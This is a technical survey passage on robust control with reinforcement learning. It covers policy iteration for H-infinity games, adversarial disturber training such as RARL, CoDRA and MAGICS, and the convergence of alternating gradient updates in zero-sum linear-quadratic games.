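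The proofs assume exact data, and errors as small as 10⁻¹⁰ are only possible without measurement noise. All the test systems were stable without control, so zero gains could serve as the starting pair. Wu and colleagues take their convergence guarantee from an earlier simultaneous algorithm, which places a stricter condition on the starting value than stability. This condition matters in the scalar game at γ = 1.1, where a negative P revealed the failure. A designer who does not compute P cannot check its sign unless they can recover it from the data afterwards.

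### Starting without a stabilising policy

Policy iteration usually has to start from a stabilising policy, as it did in Morimoto and Doya's linear task. In the scalar example at γ = 2, a gain of K = 0.5 leaves the state growing, so the total cost is infinite. The Lyapunov equation still gives P = −1.25, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The need for a stabilising policy is awkward for data-driven methods, which are meant to work without a model.

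Wu and Zhu get round this by evaluating policies over a limited time, since even an unstable system has a finite cost over ten seconds. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a horizon T and any bounded policy, and run policy iteration for the cost up to time T.
2. Take the resulting gain at time zero and test whether it stabilises the system.
3. If it does not, lengthen the horizon and repeat.

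As T grows, the gain at time zero approaches the infinite-horizon gain, which stabilises the system. To add a safety margin, the method designs the gain for a modified system that grows faster than the real one. A gain that stabilises the modified system makes the real one settle at a guaranteed rate. The data-driven version uses recordings of the original system and tests the candidate gain with a separate Lyapunov condition before applying it. Wu and Zhu demonstrate the method in simulations of a batch reactor and a two-mass-spring system. They treat only the single-player problem.

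Li and Dong also treat the single-player problem, in discrete time and with measurements of only part of the state. They multiply the dynamics by a factor small enough to make the system stable, improve the policy for the scaled system, and then raise the factor towards 1. Take x⁺ = 2x + u with Q = R = 1 and a starting gain of zero. With a factor of 0.4, the state is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, and one round of policy iteration gives K = 0.62. With this gain, the scaled system is stable for factors up to 0.72. At 0.7, another round gives K = 1.84, which stabilizes the original system and multiplies its state by 0.16 at each step. Li and Dong choose the factors from input and output data and reconstruct the state by filtering those data.

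Other methods add a bias to the evaluation step so that it works for some policies that don't stabilise the system. Wu and Zhu write that researchers have also explored this approach for zero-sum games. With a larger bias, the method can start from more policies, but it behaves more like value iteration, which converges more slowly.

A single-player method can also supply the first controller for a game, since a stabilising controller and a zero disturbance policy form a stabilising pair. This may be enough when γ is large, but the LQR gain in the scalar example shows that it may not be when γ is small.

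### Random noise in the dynamics

Wang extends data-driven policy iteration to games in which the disturber acts alongside random noise whose strength depends on the state and both inputs. For example, a motor's torque might fluctuate more when the motor pushes harder. Unlike noise of constant strength, this noise changes the Riccati equation, because each input also affects how much noise enters.

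Wang gives three learning algorithms, all based on nested loops. The on-policy algorithm collects new data in every iteration of the inner loop, and the off-policy algorithm collects it once per iteration of the outer loop. Both require every system matrix except A. The model-free algorithm requires no system matrices and uses one batch of data throughout, but it has more unknowns. With two states and one input per player, it has ten, compared with seven in the game without noise.

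The convergence proof assumes that the data satisfy a rank condition and contain exact expected values, which an engineer would in practice have to estimate by averaging over repeated runs. The only simulated system has two states and settles on average even without control. On this system, the off-policy algorithm came within 0.1 percent of the model-based solution and the on-policy algorithm within 1 percent. The model-free algorithm's errors reached 4 percent.

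## Neural-network disturbers trained in simulation

Most of the data-driven methods in the previous section rely on linear dynamics, and the nonlinear ones need basis functions that cover the state space. Neither approach suits a simulated running robot, which can have 17 state variables and whose feet strike the ground at every step. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied the minimax game to such robots. Its method, RARL, extends Morimoto and Doya's actor-disturber-critic by using neural networks for both policies and training them with a standard deep-learning algorithm.

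### Two policies trained in alternation

In RARL, the controller and the disturber each have a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Both observe the state at every time step and act simultaneously. The controller receives the task's reward r and the disturber receives −r. Training alternates between two blocks:

1. Hold the disturber fixed. Run the simulator with both policies, record the controller's actions and rewards, and use them to improve the controller. Repeat for a set number of updates.
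2. Hold the controller fixed. Run the simulator again, record the disturber's actions and rewards, and improve the disturber in the same way.

Within a block, the fixed player is part of the environment, so any single-agent algorithm can update the other player. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They alternated between training the two players because a controller that trains against one fixed disturber can overfit to it. Alternation also avoids solving for a saddle point at every update, which they considered too computationally demanding. However, it may not converge to a saddle point, as the next section discusses.

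The designer chooses where on the body the disturber pushes. Pinto and colleagues mostly chose the feet, because higher friction acts like an extra force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion. In a simulator the disturber can also do things that the controller can't, such as changing the friction mid-run, though Pinto and colleagues used only forces in their experiments. On a one-legged hopping robot, the trained disturber pushed horizontally against the motion while the robot was in the air, and upwards while the foot was on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip.

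### A limit on force instead of a price on energy

RARL leaves out the energy price γ²wᵀw. A hard push costs the disturber no more than a gentle one, and only a maximum force, set by the designer, restrains it. If the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly, the Hamiltonian then has no quadratic term in w, and the worst disturbance is always at the limit. With V as the cost and a single disturbance input,

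w = w_max · sign(kᵀ∇V)

On the pendulum, the H-infinity disturber at γ = 2 pushes with a torque of 6.5 θ + 2.1 θ′, which shrinks as the pendulum settles. The ideal RARL disturber pushes at full strength however small the lean. The pendulum therefore never settles, and the total cost is finite only because future costs are discounted or the episode ends.

The limit w_max also restricts RARL's protection against model error. An exact solution of the game would limit the cost under every disturbance within w_max. For a pendulum of 3 kg instead of 1 kg, the equivalent disturbance is two thirds of the motor's torque. If w_max is 1 newton-metre, the solution covers this error only while the motor applies less than 1.5 newton-metres, which can hold up the 3 kg pendulum only at leans of less than 3 degrees. The H-infinity bound has no such cutoff in the linear model, because it allows the disturbance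 to grow with the motion. RARL also gives no bound on the L2 gain, so the designer can't use the small-gain theorem to work out which model errors the controller will tolerate.

The designer tunes RARL by setting the limit on the disturber's force. With a limit of zero, RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. If the limit is too high, the disturber can always prevent the controller from doing the task. Pinto and colleagues compare the limit to a level of risk aversion, because a stronger disturber makes the controller train on a worse percentile of its possible runs.

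### RARL's results on four simulated robots

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on four moving robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and on a pendulum. For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random seeds and compared them with TRPO without a disturber. Training ran for 500 iterations per policy on the moving robots. The table gives the reward and standard deviation of each method's best policy when nothing disturbs the robot.

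| Robot | Where the disturber pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer, three links in a viscous fluid | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper, a single leg | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy was 7 percent better on HalfCheetah and 8 percent better on Walker2d, but about 1 percent worse on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over seeds, RARL did better on all four robots, so the improvement on Swimmer and Hopper must have come from the weaker training runs. RARL's results on Hopper also varied much less between seeds.

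*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* tested robustness by training a new disturber against each finished controller. RARL's controllers did better than TRPO's, as expected, since they had trained against similar disturbers. The tests with changed masses and friction are more informative, because both were constant during training. RARL's controllers kept more of their reward than TRPO's on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. When mass and friction changed together, RARL's controllers got more reward than TRPO's for most combinations on the two robots tested, Hopper and HalfCheetah.

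These 2017 results showed that training against a disturber can help complex robots handle errors that were not simulated in training. They don't show that the disturber has to learn its forces, because the baseline was trained without any disturbing forces and RARL was not compared with training under random pushes. RARL also used extra simulated runs to train the disturber.

### Keeping the disturber from overwhelming training

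Learning to topple a robot is often easier than learning to balance it. If the disturber learns faster than the controller, nearly every run ends in failure and the controller has few successes to learn from. Designers can weaken the disturber, let it act less often or update it more slowly. But Zhai, Luo and colleagues argue in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that it is hard to trade off stable training against robustness this way.

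A controller trained against one disturber can learn a strategy that works only against that disturber. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky et al., 2020) proposes training the controller against a population of disturbers, so that such a strategy earns less reward. However, each disturber needs its own training, and using a population doesn't by itself limit how strong the disturbers become.

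**A dissipation constraint.** The approach of Zhai and colleagues, published in 2022, adapts the dissipation inequality that van der Schaft used to prove the L2-gain bound. A third network learns a function F that plays the part of stored energy. On average over the states that the robot visits, the two policies should satisfy

E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½(γ²|w| − |r|)

where |w| and |r| are the sizes of the disturbance and the reward at that step. The training multiplies any excess of the left side over the right by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the objectives of both players. This gives the controller an extra incentive to stabilise the robot and discourages the disturber from destabilising it. Unlike an energy price, the constraint doesn't discourage force as such. For a given amount of harm, a larger |w| makes the excess smaller, so the disturber loses most when it does a lot of damage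 with little force.

The theorem behind the constraint doesn't fully apply to the algorithm. It requires F to be nonnegative, but Zhai and colleagues train F to match the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. The exact advantage averages zero over the policy's actions, so it is negative for some of them. The inequality also treats the reward as the error output. This makes sense if the reward is the negative of a cost, but a robot that runs well collects large positive rewards, and limiting their size doesn't limit error.

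The method still did well in tests with 100 combinations of masses and seven training seeds. The baselines were RARL and training without a disturber using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Robot | PPO | RARL | With the dissipation constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 66.7 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

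The success rate on Hopper was nearly double that of RARL, but more than 60 percent of episodes still failed. Zhai and colleagues also transferred a controller directly from simulation to a real quadcopter and report that it outperformed a conventional PID controller, which responds to the error, its integral and its rate of change.

*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) puts the penalty on disturbance energy, −γ²wᵀw, back into the cost. Both players learn from a single critic, a neural network that estimates the Q-function Q(x, u, w). The controller changes its policy to lower Q, and the disturber changes its own to raise Q. Both update at every step using stored data, instead of taking turns in long blocks. The practical version trains two critics and uses the higher of their cost estimates to reduce the risk of underestimating the cost.

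The algorithm also adjusts γ during training. It keeps a running estimate J of the total cost minus γ² times the disturbance energy, and after each step it changes γ by a small multiple of J. If J is positive, γ rises, which penalizes disturbances more heavily. If J is negative, γ falls, which makes the requirement stricter. When training ends with J at or below zero, the ratio of cost to disturbance energy is at most γ² for the disturber used in training, but another disturbance could produce a higher ratio.

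Lee and Lee tested the method on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. The controller set the motor speeds, and the disturber applied a force in three dimensions. For comparison, they trained four standard methods in random winds without a disturber. They limited these winds to 5 metres per second because stronger winds prevented the standard methods from learning reasonable policies. They then flew every controller along three paths in random winds, with 500 episodes per test.

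On the first path, in winds of up to 5 metres per second, the robust method had an average total cost of −9.20, compared with −7.63 for the best alternative, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). In winds of up to 20 metres per second, the robust method's cost was −5.04 and DDPG's was 0.18. Costs can be negative because the quadrotor receives a fixed bonus for every time step.

DDPG followed the target more closely in the light wind, with an average position error of 0.12–0.13 metres over the three paths, compared with 0.16–0.17 metres for the robust method. In the strongest wind, DDPG's error rose to 0.35–0.37 metres, while the robust method's rose only to 0.21–0.22 metres. Lee and Lee think DDPG is vulnerable to strong wind because it tilts and oscillates more.

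Part of the difference in strong wind may come from the training, since the standard methods were trained only in light winds. The fixed bonus weakens the connection with H-infinity control, because it can make J negative even when the tracking errors exceed what γ would allow. Lee and Lee report an empirical H-infinity norm, which is the average ratio of cost to disturbance energy in the test winds and so doesn't measure the worst case. On the first path in the strongest wind, it was 140 for the robust method and 77 for DDPG.

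Researchers usually train legged robots with random pushes. In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that raising the maximum random push from the usual 30 newtons to 100 made training collapse. Raising it gradually avoided the collapse, but the final controller was worse than one trained against a learned disturber. A random push ignores what the robot is doing, so it often comes at a moment or in a direction that teaches the controller little.

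Their disturber observes the robot's state and chooses a force w of up to 100 newtons. The task reward covers following speed commands, keeping the body level and staying at the right height, and the cost C is the highest possible task reward minus the reward received. The disturber maximises the discounted total of C − η|w|, while the controller maximises its reward subject to C − η|w| being negative on average. The constant η sets how much performance the robot can lose per newton. It isn't an L2 gain, because it multiplies the size of the force rather than its square. Doubling the force therefore doubles the allowed loss, whereas the H-infinity bound would let it quadruple.

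The algorithm enforces the condition by adding a penalty to the controller's objective and adjusting the penalty's weight during training, a technique called dual gradient descent. The weight rises while the controller violates the condition and falls when the controller meets it. A controller trained without the condition failed immediately.

Long and colleagues also prove that a condition on single steps is enough to meet the long-run one. Let V_C be the expected future cost. If on average

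C − η|w| < V_C(s) − V_C(s′)

at every step, then adding up the steps cancels all the values of V_C except the first and the last. Their difference is bounded, so its average over a long run goes to zero. The argument resembles the proof of the L2-gain bound, with V_C as the stored energy. It covers only the disturber used in training, whereas the dissipation inequality in van der Schaft's proof holds for every disturbance.

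Long and colleagues transferred the controllers to two real four-legged robots, a Unitree Aliengo that walked normally and a Unitree A1 that walked on its hind legs. The Aliengo crossed slopes, stairs and greasy surfaces while people pushed or pulled it. Their project page also shows 3 kg and 5 kg balls hitting a standing robot, and a comparison with the manufacturer's built-in controller on a greased surface. These demonstrations show that the controllers work outside the simulator, but not how often they succeed.

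### The ratio of cost to disturbance energy

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) leave the reward unchanged and restrain the disturber through the objective. In their method, CoDRA, the controller minimises the ratio J₁/J₂ and the disturber maximises it, where J₁ is the expected discounted total of the cost and J₂ is the expected discounted total of wᵀw.

Differentiating the ratio directly gives (J₂∇J₁ − J₁∇J₂)/J₂². The size of this gradient depends strongly on the scales of J₁ and J₂, which change during training. Lee and Lee therefore take the logarithm, which requires both totals to be positive:

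L = ln J₁ − ln J₂

The logarithm always increases with the ratio, so each player's best response to the other stays the same. The derivative of ln J is the derivative of J divided by J. With θ for the controller's parameters and φ for the disturber's, the gradients are

∇_θ L = ∇_θ J₁ / J₁

∇_φ L = ∇_φ J₁ / J₁ − ∇_φ J₂ / J₂

Lee and Lee neglect the controller's effect on the disturbance energy J₂, which is only indirect, through the states in which the disturber has to act. The controller's gradient therefore has no J₂ term, and the controller is updated in the same direction as in ordinary cost minimisation, with a different step size. The disturber gains from a stronger push only if the push raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the disturbance energy.

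This can make the disturber push too weakly. Suppose the pendulum's initial lean produces a cost of 1 without any disturbance, and a disturbance with energy E raises the cost to 1 + 4E. The ratio of cost to energy is then 4 + 1/E, which is 5 at E = 1 and 104 at E = 0.01. The disturber maximizes this ratio by making its push as small as possible, because the initial lean produces a cost anyway.

Lee and Lee's implementation changes this. They use two critics, one for the cost and one for the disturbance energy, and divide each critic's gradient by 1 plus the absolute value of its average over a batch of stored states. Adding 1 avoids division by a number close to zero. As long as the averages are positive, the updates then follow the gradient of ln(1 + J₁) − ln(1 + J₂), so the disturber in effect maximises (1 + J₁)/(1 + J₂). In the example this ratio is (2 + 4E)/(1 + E), which rises from 2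 without a disturbance to 3 at E = 1 and approaches 4 for very large disturbances, so the disturber now gains by making the disturbance larger.

More generally, if a disturbance of energy E raises the cost from a to a + cE, a stronger push increases the disturber's objective when c is greater than 1 + a. If the objective instead subtracts γ² times the energy, a stronger push increases it when c is greater than γ². The added constant has some of the same effect as γ, although Lee and Lee present CoDRA as needing no trade-off parameter. The constant's effect depends on the units of cost and force, and they set it to 1 in all their experiments.

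Lee and Lee describe H-infinity control as a motivation for CoDRA and claim no formal guarantee. CoDRA's ratio applies to one controller and one disturber, and a disturbance the disturber never learned could produce a higher ratio. They tested CoDRA only on two simulated pendulums, and it showed a clear advantage only on the two-link one.

### Disturbing the actions or varying the physics

Action-robust training, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed in 2019, has the disturber interfere with the controller's commands instead of pushing on the body. Lee and Lee describe two versions. In one, the disturber's action replaces the controller's with probability α. In the other, the robot executes the mixture

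(1 − α)u + αw

With α = 0.1, which they used in their tests, the controller supplies nine tenths of the command in the mixture version and acts alone nine times out of ten in the replacement version. This limits the disturber's influence without penalizing the energy of its disturbances, and it is a natural way to prepare for unreliable motors. Deshpande, Minai and Kumar used a method of this kind to train a quadcopter position controller in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control*.

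A disturber that acts only through the motors can't reproduce a sideways push on the torso or a slippery floor. On the single pendulum, this limitation matters little when the mass is wrong, because that error is equivalent to an error in the motor's torque. It may matter more for a running robot, where a change in mass acts like forces on parts of the body that no motor controls directly. In the mass tests by Zhai and colleagues, the mixture version succeeded in 46.8 percent of episodes on HalfCheetah and 12.9 percent on Hopper, which was worse than PPO without a disturber.

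Domain randomisation trains a controller without an opponent. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws physical parameters such as masses or friction coefficients from ranges the designer chooses, and the controller learns to do well on average over them. For the single pendulum on a cart, Lee and Lee multiplied the pole's mass by a random factor between 0.25 and 8 and the cart's by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They drew the factors on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a mass was as likely as halving it.

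Domain randomisation uses what the designer knows about the structure of the model error. When a pendulum's mass is randomised, for example, the controller trains only on physically possible pendulums. But the designer has to know which parameters are uncertain and by how much, and Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list every way a simulator might differ from the real world.

A controller can also perform well on average but poorly on a few unlikely combinations of parameters. EPOpt, a 2016 method by Rajeswaran and colleagues, samples parameters in the same way but trains the controller only on the worst percentile of runs. This brings it closer to a worst-case method, but it still can't prepare the controller for errors outside the chosen ranges.

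## Whether alternating training finds the min-max solution

When a policy trains in a fixed environment, its cost should fall over time, so the cost can be used to measure progress. In a game, each player's update changes the other player's problem, so the cost may rise and fall throughout training. RARL trains its controller and disturber in turns, without a proof that they approach a saddle point. Alternating training can fail to reach one even in a game where each player adjusts only a single number.

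### Gradient steps on a simple game

Let one player choose x to minimise f(x, y) = xy, while the other chooses y to maximise it. The saddle point is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Every step therefore moves the players further from the saddle point, and they spiral outwards however small η is. With η = 0.1, their distance from it doubles in about 140 steps.

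Taking turns stops the spiral but doesn't bring the players closer to the saddle point. If y responds to the updated value x′ instead of x, (x, y) moves around that point on an ellipse. Longer turns are worse because the best x against a fixed y = 1 is minus infinity.

Adding the curvature terms ½ax² − ½ay² to f makes simultaneous steps converge as long as η is below 2a/(1 + a²). In the H-infinity game, the penalties on control effort and disturbance energy provide this kind of curvature, but RARL leaves out the penalty on disturbance energy.

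In *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) note that earlier work found such cycling in plain gradient methods. They add that finding a saddle point is NP-hard in the worst case when the cost is neither convex for the minimising player nor concave for the maximising one.

In control problems, unlike with f(x, y) = xy, some pairs of policies make the system unstable, and the total cost is then usually infinite. If an update produces such a pair, the algorithm has no meaningful gradient to follow, and a real machine may be damaged.

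### Nested updates in the linear-quadratic game

Linear systems with quadratic costs make a good test case because the game Riccati equation gives the min-max solution. The control is u = −Kx and the disturbance is w = Lx, and policy-gradient methods adjust the gains K and L directly.

Zhang, Yang and Başar proved that the cost in this game is neither convex in K nor concave in L. They also proved that a stabilising pair of gains is the saddle point if both gradients are zero there, its cost matrix P is positive definite, and two technical conditions hold. An algorithm that converges to such a pair has therefore found the saddle point, but this result does not guarantee convergence.

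Their algorithm uses two loops. The inner loop trains the controller until it is optimal against the current disturber. The outer loop then changes the disturber by one gradient step. With L fixed, the controller faces an ordinary LQR problem, provided that

Q − γ²LᵀL is positive definite

This condition means the state cost always exceeds the disturber's energy penalty, so the controller can't lower its total cost by letting the state diverge. After each step, the algorithm projects L back onto the set of gains that satisfy the condition with a small margin.

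If the saddle point satisfies the condition, the algorithm provably converges to it. The average squared size of the outer-loop updates, scaled by the step size, falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Close to the saddle point, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

This condition is hard to meet. In the pendulum game at γ = 2, the disturber's energy penalty at a given lean is about 170 times the cost of the lean, so a projection based on the condition would keep the algorithm away from the saddle point. In Zhang, Yang and Başar's simulations, the algorithm often converged without the projection, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

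Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, removed both the condition and the projection. In their algorithms, one player leads and the other follows, and either player can lead if the starting policies are suitable. The leader takes natural gradient steps, which divide the gradient by Σ, the sum of xxᵀ along the trajectory, to remove the effect of which states the system visited. They prove convergence at a rate of 1/t for natural gradient steps and at a much faster quadratic rate for quasi-Newton steps.

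Bu and colleagues also warn that a finite cost doesn't prove that the system is stable. For some pairs of gains, the state can grow while the state cost and the energy penalty cancel out, so the growth adds nothing to the total cost.

### How greedy alternation destabilises a system

In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied RARL's alternation to a system with a single state. With the signs of both inputs reversed to match the convention used here, the system and its running cost are

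x⁺ = 2.7x + 0.45u + 0.15w and x² + u² − 2.0736w²

so γ = 1.44. The saddle point is K = 5.50 and L = 0.88. Without a disturbance, any K between 3.78 and 8.22 stabilises the system.

Suppose training starts from K = 4.6 and L = 0, where the state shrinks to 0.63 times its size at each step. If the disturber trains while K stays fixed, L grows until the system is unstable. The controller K = 4.6 has an L2 gain of 1.91, which exceeds γ, so its worst-case cost is infinite. The state stops decaying once L reaches 2.47. Smaller steps don't help, and Zhang and colleagues show the same outcome with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

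A better starting controller can fail too. At K = 6.6 the L2 gain is 1.37, which meets the bound, and the disturber's training converges to L = −2.56. L is negative because this controller overcorrects, reversing the sign of the state at every step, and the disturber makes the swings larger by pushing in the same direction as the controller.

Now the disturber stays fixed while the controller trains. If the controller weakens, the disturber's push helps stabilise the system. The controller also benefits from the disturber's energy penalty, which is 13.6x² per step, while the state penalty is only x². The table, calculated from the equations above, shows what happens as K falls.

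| K | Cost from x = 1 against the fixed disturber | Factor multiplying the state at each step, without a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 54.1 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.90 |
| 3.5 | −0.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | −54 | 1.35 |

The cost keeps improving after the controller no longer stabilises the undisturbed system, and it goes to minus infinity as K approaches 2.92. Zhang and colleagues report that K moves directly toward the unstable region if its updates continue long enough. The right-hand saddle-point inequality can fail in this way when a controller trains against a fixed disturber.

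This example combines RARL's order of training with the H-infinity game's energy penalty, which RARL lacks. The result therefore applies more directly to methods that use this penalty and train each player for a long time against a fixed opponent.

### One controller step at a time

As a remedy, Zhang, Hu and Başar propose a different update schedule and require a starting controller that already keeps the L2 gain below γ, a condition they call robust stability. In the example, K must lie between 4.95 and 6.66, a much narrower range than the one that stabilises the system. Wang's nested-loop method has a similar requirement.

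The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Hold K fixed and train the disturber from L = 0 until it reaches its best response.
2. Change K by a single natural gradient step against that response.

The controller is now in the outer loop, the reverse of the order in Zhang, Yang and Başar's algorithm. One update with the largest step size that the theorem allows takes K from 6.6 to 5.78. At this gain the controller no longer overcorrects, and the disturber's best response changes from −2.56 to 0.40. Further updates with the same step size take K to 5.66 and then 5.59, towards 5.50. Greedy alternation starts in the same direction but keeps training against L = −2.56 long after that has stopped being the worst disturbance.

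The paper proves three results for linear-quadratic games in discrete time with exact gradients:

- If K meets the bound and the step size is small enough, the next K also meets it.
- From any K that meets the bound, the outer loop converges to the saddle-point controller at a rate of 1/N after N steps.
- The inner loop keeps the system stable and converges at a linear rate.

Solving the inner loop fully before every controller step takes a lot of computation. In simulations that started from a controller satisfying the bound, one disturber step per controller step also worked well, as did simultaneous steps with equal step sizes. However, some runs with several disturber steps per controller step failed to converge or violated the bound, even when the starting controller satisfied it. Zhang and colleagues say it remains unclear which starting conditions simultaneous updates need.

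They also suggest a way to find a suitable starting controller. Beginning with any stabilising K, they estimate how a small change in each entry of K affects the H-infinity norm, then move K in the direction that lowers the norm. In the example, this takes K from 4.6 into the range that meets the bound, after which simultaneous steps converge to the saddle point. They leave a guarantee for this procedure to future work. The procedure also needs reliable values of the norm, which can be hard to measure on a real machine.

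### Staying within the bound without projection

The double-loop algorithm never projects K back into the range that meets the bound. A year earlier, *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) had proved a similar property for a related problem and called it implicit regularisation. That problem is to minimise an upper bound on the H2 norm while keeping the H-infinity norm below γ, and it includes risk-sensitive control as a special case.

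For LQR, staying among the stabilising controllers is easier, because the cost rises to infinity at the edge of that set. Any method that lowers the cost in small enough steps therefore stays inside. The worst-case cost need not rise this way at the edge of the set of controllers that meet the H-infinity bound. In the one-state example, the worst-case cost from x = 1 is 34 at the saddle point, 54 at K = 6.6 and 48 at K = 4.95, the lower edge of the range, but infinite just below that edge. A step from K = 6.6 to the edge would therefore lower the cost, and a slightly longer one would break the bound.

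Two kinds of steps avoid this danger, for a reason that goes back to the dissipation inequality. Let P be the worst-case cost matrix of the current controller K. A new controller K′ also meets the bound, apart from a technical step to make the inequality strict, if

Q + K′ᵀRK′ + (A − BK′)ᵀP̃(A − BK′) ≤ P

Here P̃ is the matrix P increased by the damage that the worst disturbance can do in one step. The two sides are equal when K′ = K. The left side is quadratic in K′ and has its minimum at

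K′ = (R + BᵀP̃B)⁻¹BᵀP̃A

A Gauss-Newton step with η = ½ goes directly to this minimum, so it does not increase the left side, and the old P therefore certifies the new controller. Shorter Gauss-Newton steps also satisfy the inequality, as do natural gradient steps with η at most 1/(2‖R + BᵀP̃B‖).

A plain gradient step multiplies the natural gradient by a matrix that depends on the states the system visits under the worst disturbance. This can change the step's direction, so the argument no longer applies. The matrix can also grow without limit near the edge of the bound, which makes a fixed step size risky there. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether plain gradient steps stay within the bound.

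They prove that natural gradient and Gauss-Newton steps converge to the global optimum at a rate of 1/N, where N is the number of iterations, from any controller that meets the bound. Under a further condition on how disturbances enter the system, both methods converge faster near the optimum. Gauss-Newton with step size η = ½ then converges quadratically, like the Newton-type policy iteration described earlier.

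### Gradients estimated from trial runs

All these proofs assume exact gradients, which normally require a model. A derivative-free method instead runs the system with slightly perturbed gains and estimates the gradient from the resulting costs. Sampling errors in this estimate make it harder to keep the controller within the bound. The 2019 proof of implicit regularisation doesn't rule out the controller coming arbitrarily close to the bound, where a small error in the gradient could push it over.

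Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, proved that their method keeps a uniform margin from the limit, and used this to show that a finite number of sampled runs is enough to solve the problem. They describe this as the first sample-complexity result for policy-gradient methods in linear risk-sensitive and robust control. The result also covers the zero-sum game.

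The result holds for runs of a fixed, finite length, with a separate gain for each time step. A linear system's state stays finite over a finite number of steps, so the method avoids the infinite costs that instability causes over an endless run. Using one constant gain to keep a pendulum upright indefinitely still requires a separate stability argument.

### What carries over to neural networks

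The convergence theorems depend on features of linear-quadratic games that neural-network training lacks. A network's gradient can be zero at a pair of policies that is not a saddle point, and the inner loop is not guaranteed to find the disturber's best response. The counterexamples are more relevant to networks, because a method that can fail on a one-state linear system has no general guarantee of working on a robot. Two practices from the linear-quadratic results also seem worth trying with networks: starting from a controller that already tolerates some disturbance, and letting the disturber respond before the controller has changed much.

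A simple game shows why the disturber's speed matters. Let x minimise and y maximise

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − ½y²

The best response to x is y = 2x, which gives f = x², so the min-max solution is x = 0. If y is fixed at 0, however, x can lower f by moving away from zero, much as the controller did in the one-state example. With equal learning rates, small simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards. They converge if y's learning rate is more than twice x's.

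*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to train neural-network controllers. It treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates how the followers will respond. The controller leads and the disturber follows. The algorithm gives the disturber a higher learning rate rather than explicitly calculating its response.

The critic is the player that anticipates. An ordinary critic update treats both policies as fixed, although both will change in response to the new critic. The Stackelberg gradient corrects for this:

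total gradient = ∇L − h₁ᵀH⁻¹h₂

L is the critic's prediction error, and h₂ is its gradient with respect to the two policies. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the players' objective with respect to their policies, and h₁ measures how the players' gradients change with the critic. With these terms, a critic update takes about 5.5 times as much computation in advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learns from fresh runs, and 10.5 times as much in soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored data. Approximating H reduces the SAC factor to 1.8.

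Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to a local min-max solution if it starts close enough to one, the disturber learns sufficiently faster than the controller, and the critic learns more slowly than both. The solution must have strict curvature, which excludes games like f(x, y) = xy. The theorem doesn't include a method for finding a close enough starting point. It also assumes that gradient errors average to zero, which the approximation of H that takes less computation may violate.

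They tested the method on a pendulum in which the controller and the disturber apply opposing torques. The controller wins if it swings the pendulum up in time and keeps it within 10 degrees of vertical. The equal-rates method gives all players the same learning rate, and the faster-disturber method omits only the critic's Stackelberg gradient. The table gives the percentage of games each controller won with A2C, in five sets of 100 games per match-up.

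| Controller | MAGICS disturber | Faster-disturber method's disturber | Equal-rates method's disturber |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8 | 67.4 | 74.6 |
| Faster disturber only | 36.4 | 40.6 | 38.2 |
| Equal rates | 59.6 | 58.0 | 53.0 |

The MAGICS controller did best against every disturber. Training against a faster disturber without the Stackelberg gradient produced the worst controller, so the change in learning rates alone cannot explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues also argue that the Stackelberg gradient makes the disturber stronger, but the table gives little support for this, because the equal-rates controller won more often against the MAGICS disturber than against its own.

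With SAC, the differences were smaller. Against the MAGICS disturber, the MAGICS controller won 66.5 percent of games and the equal-rates controller won 61.3 percent. Against the equal-rates disturber, the controller from the faster-disturber method won 83.0 percent, slightly more than the MAGICS controller's 80.8 percent.

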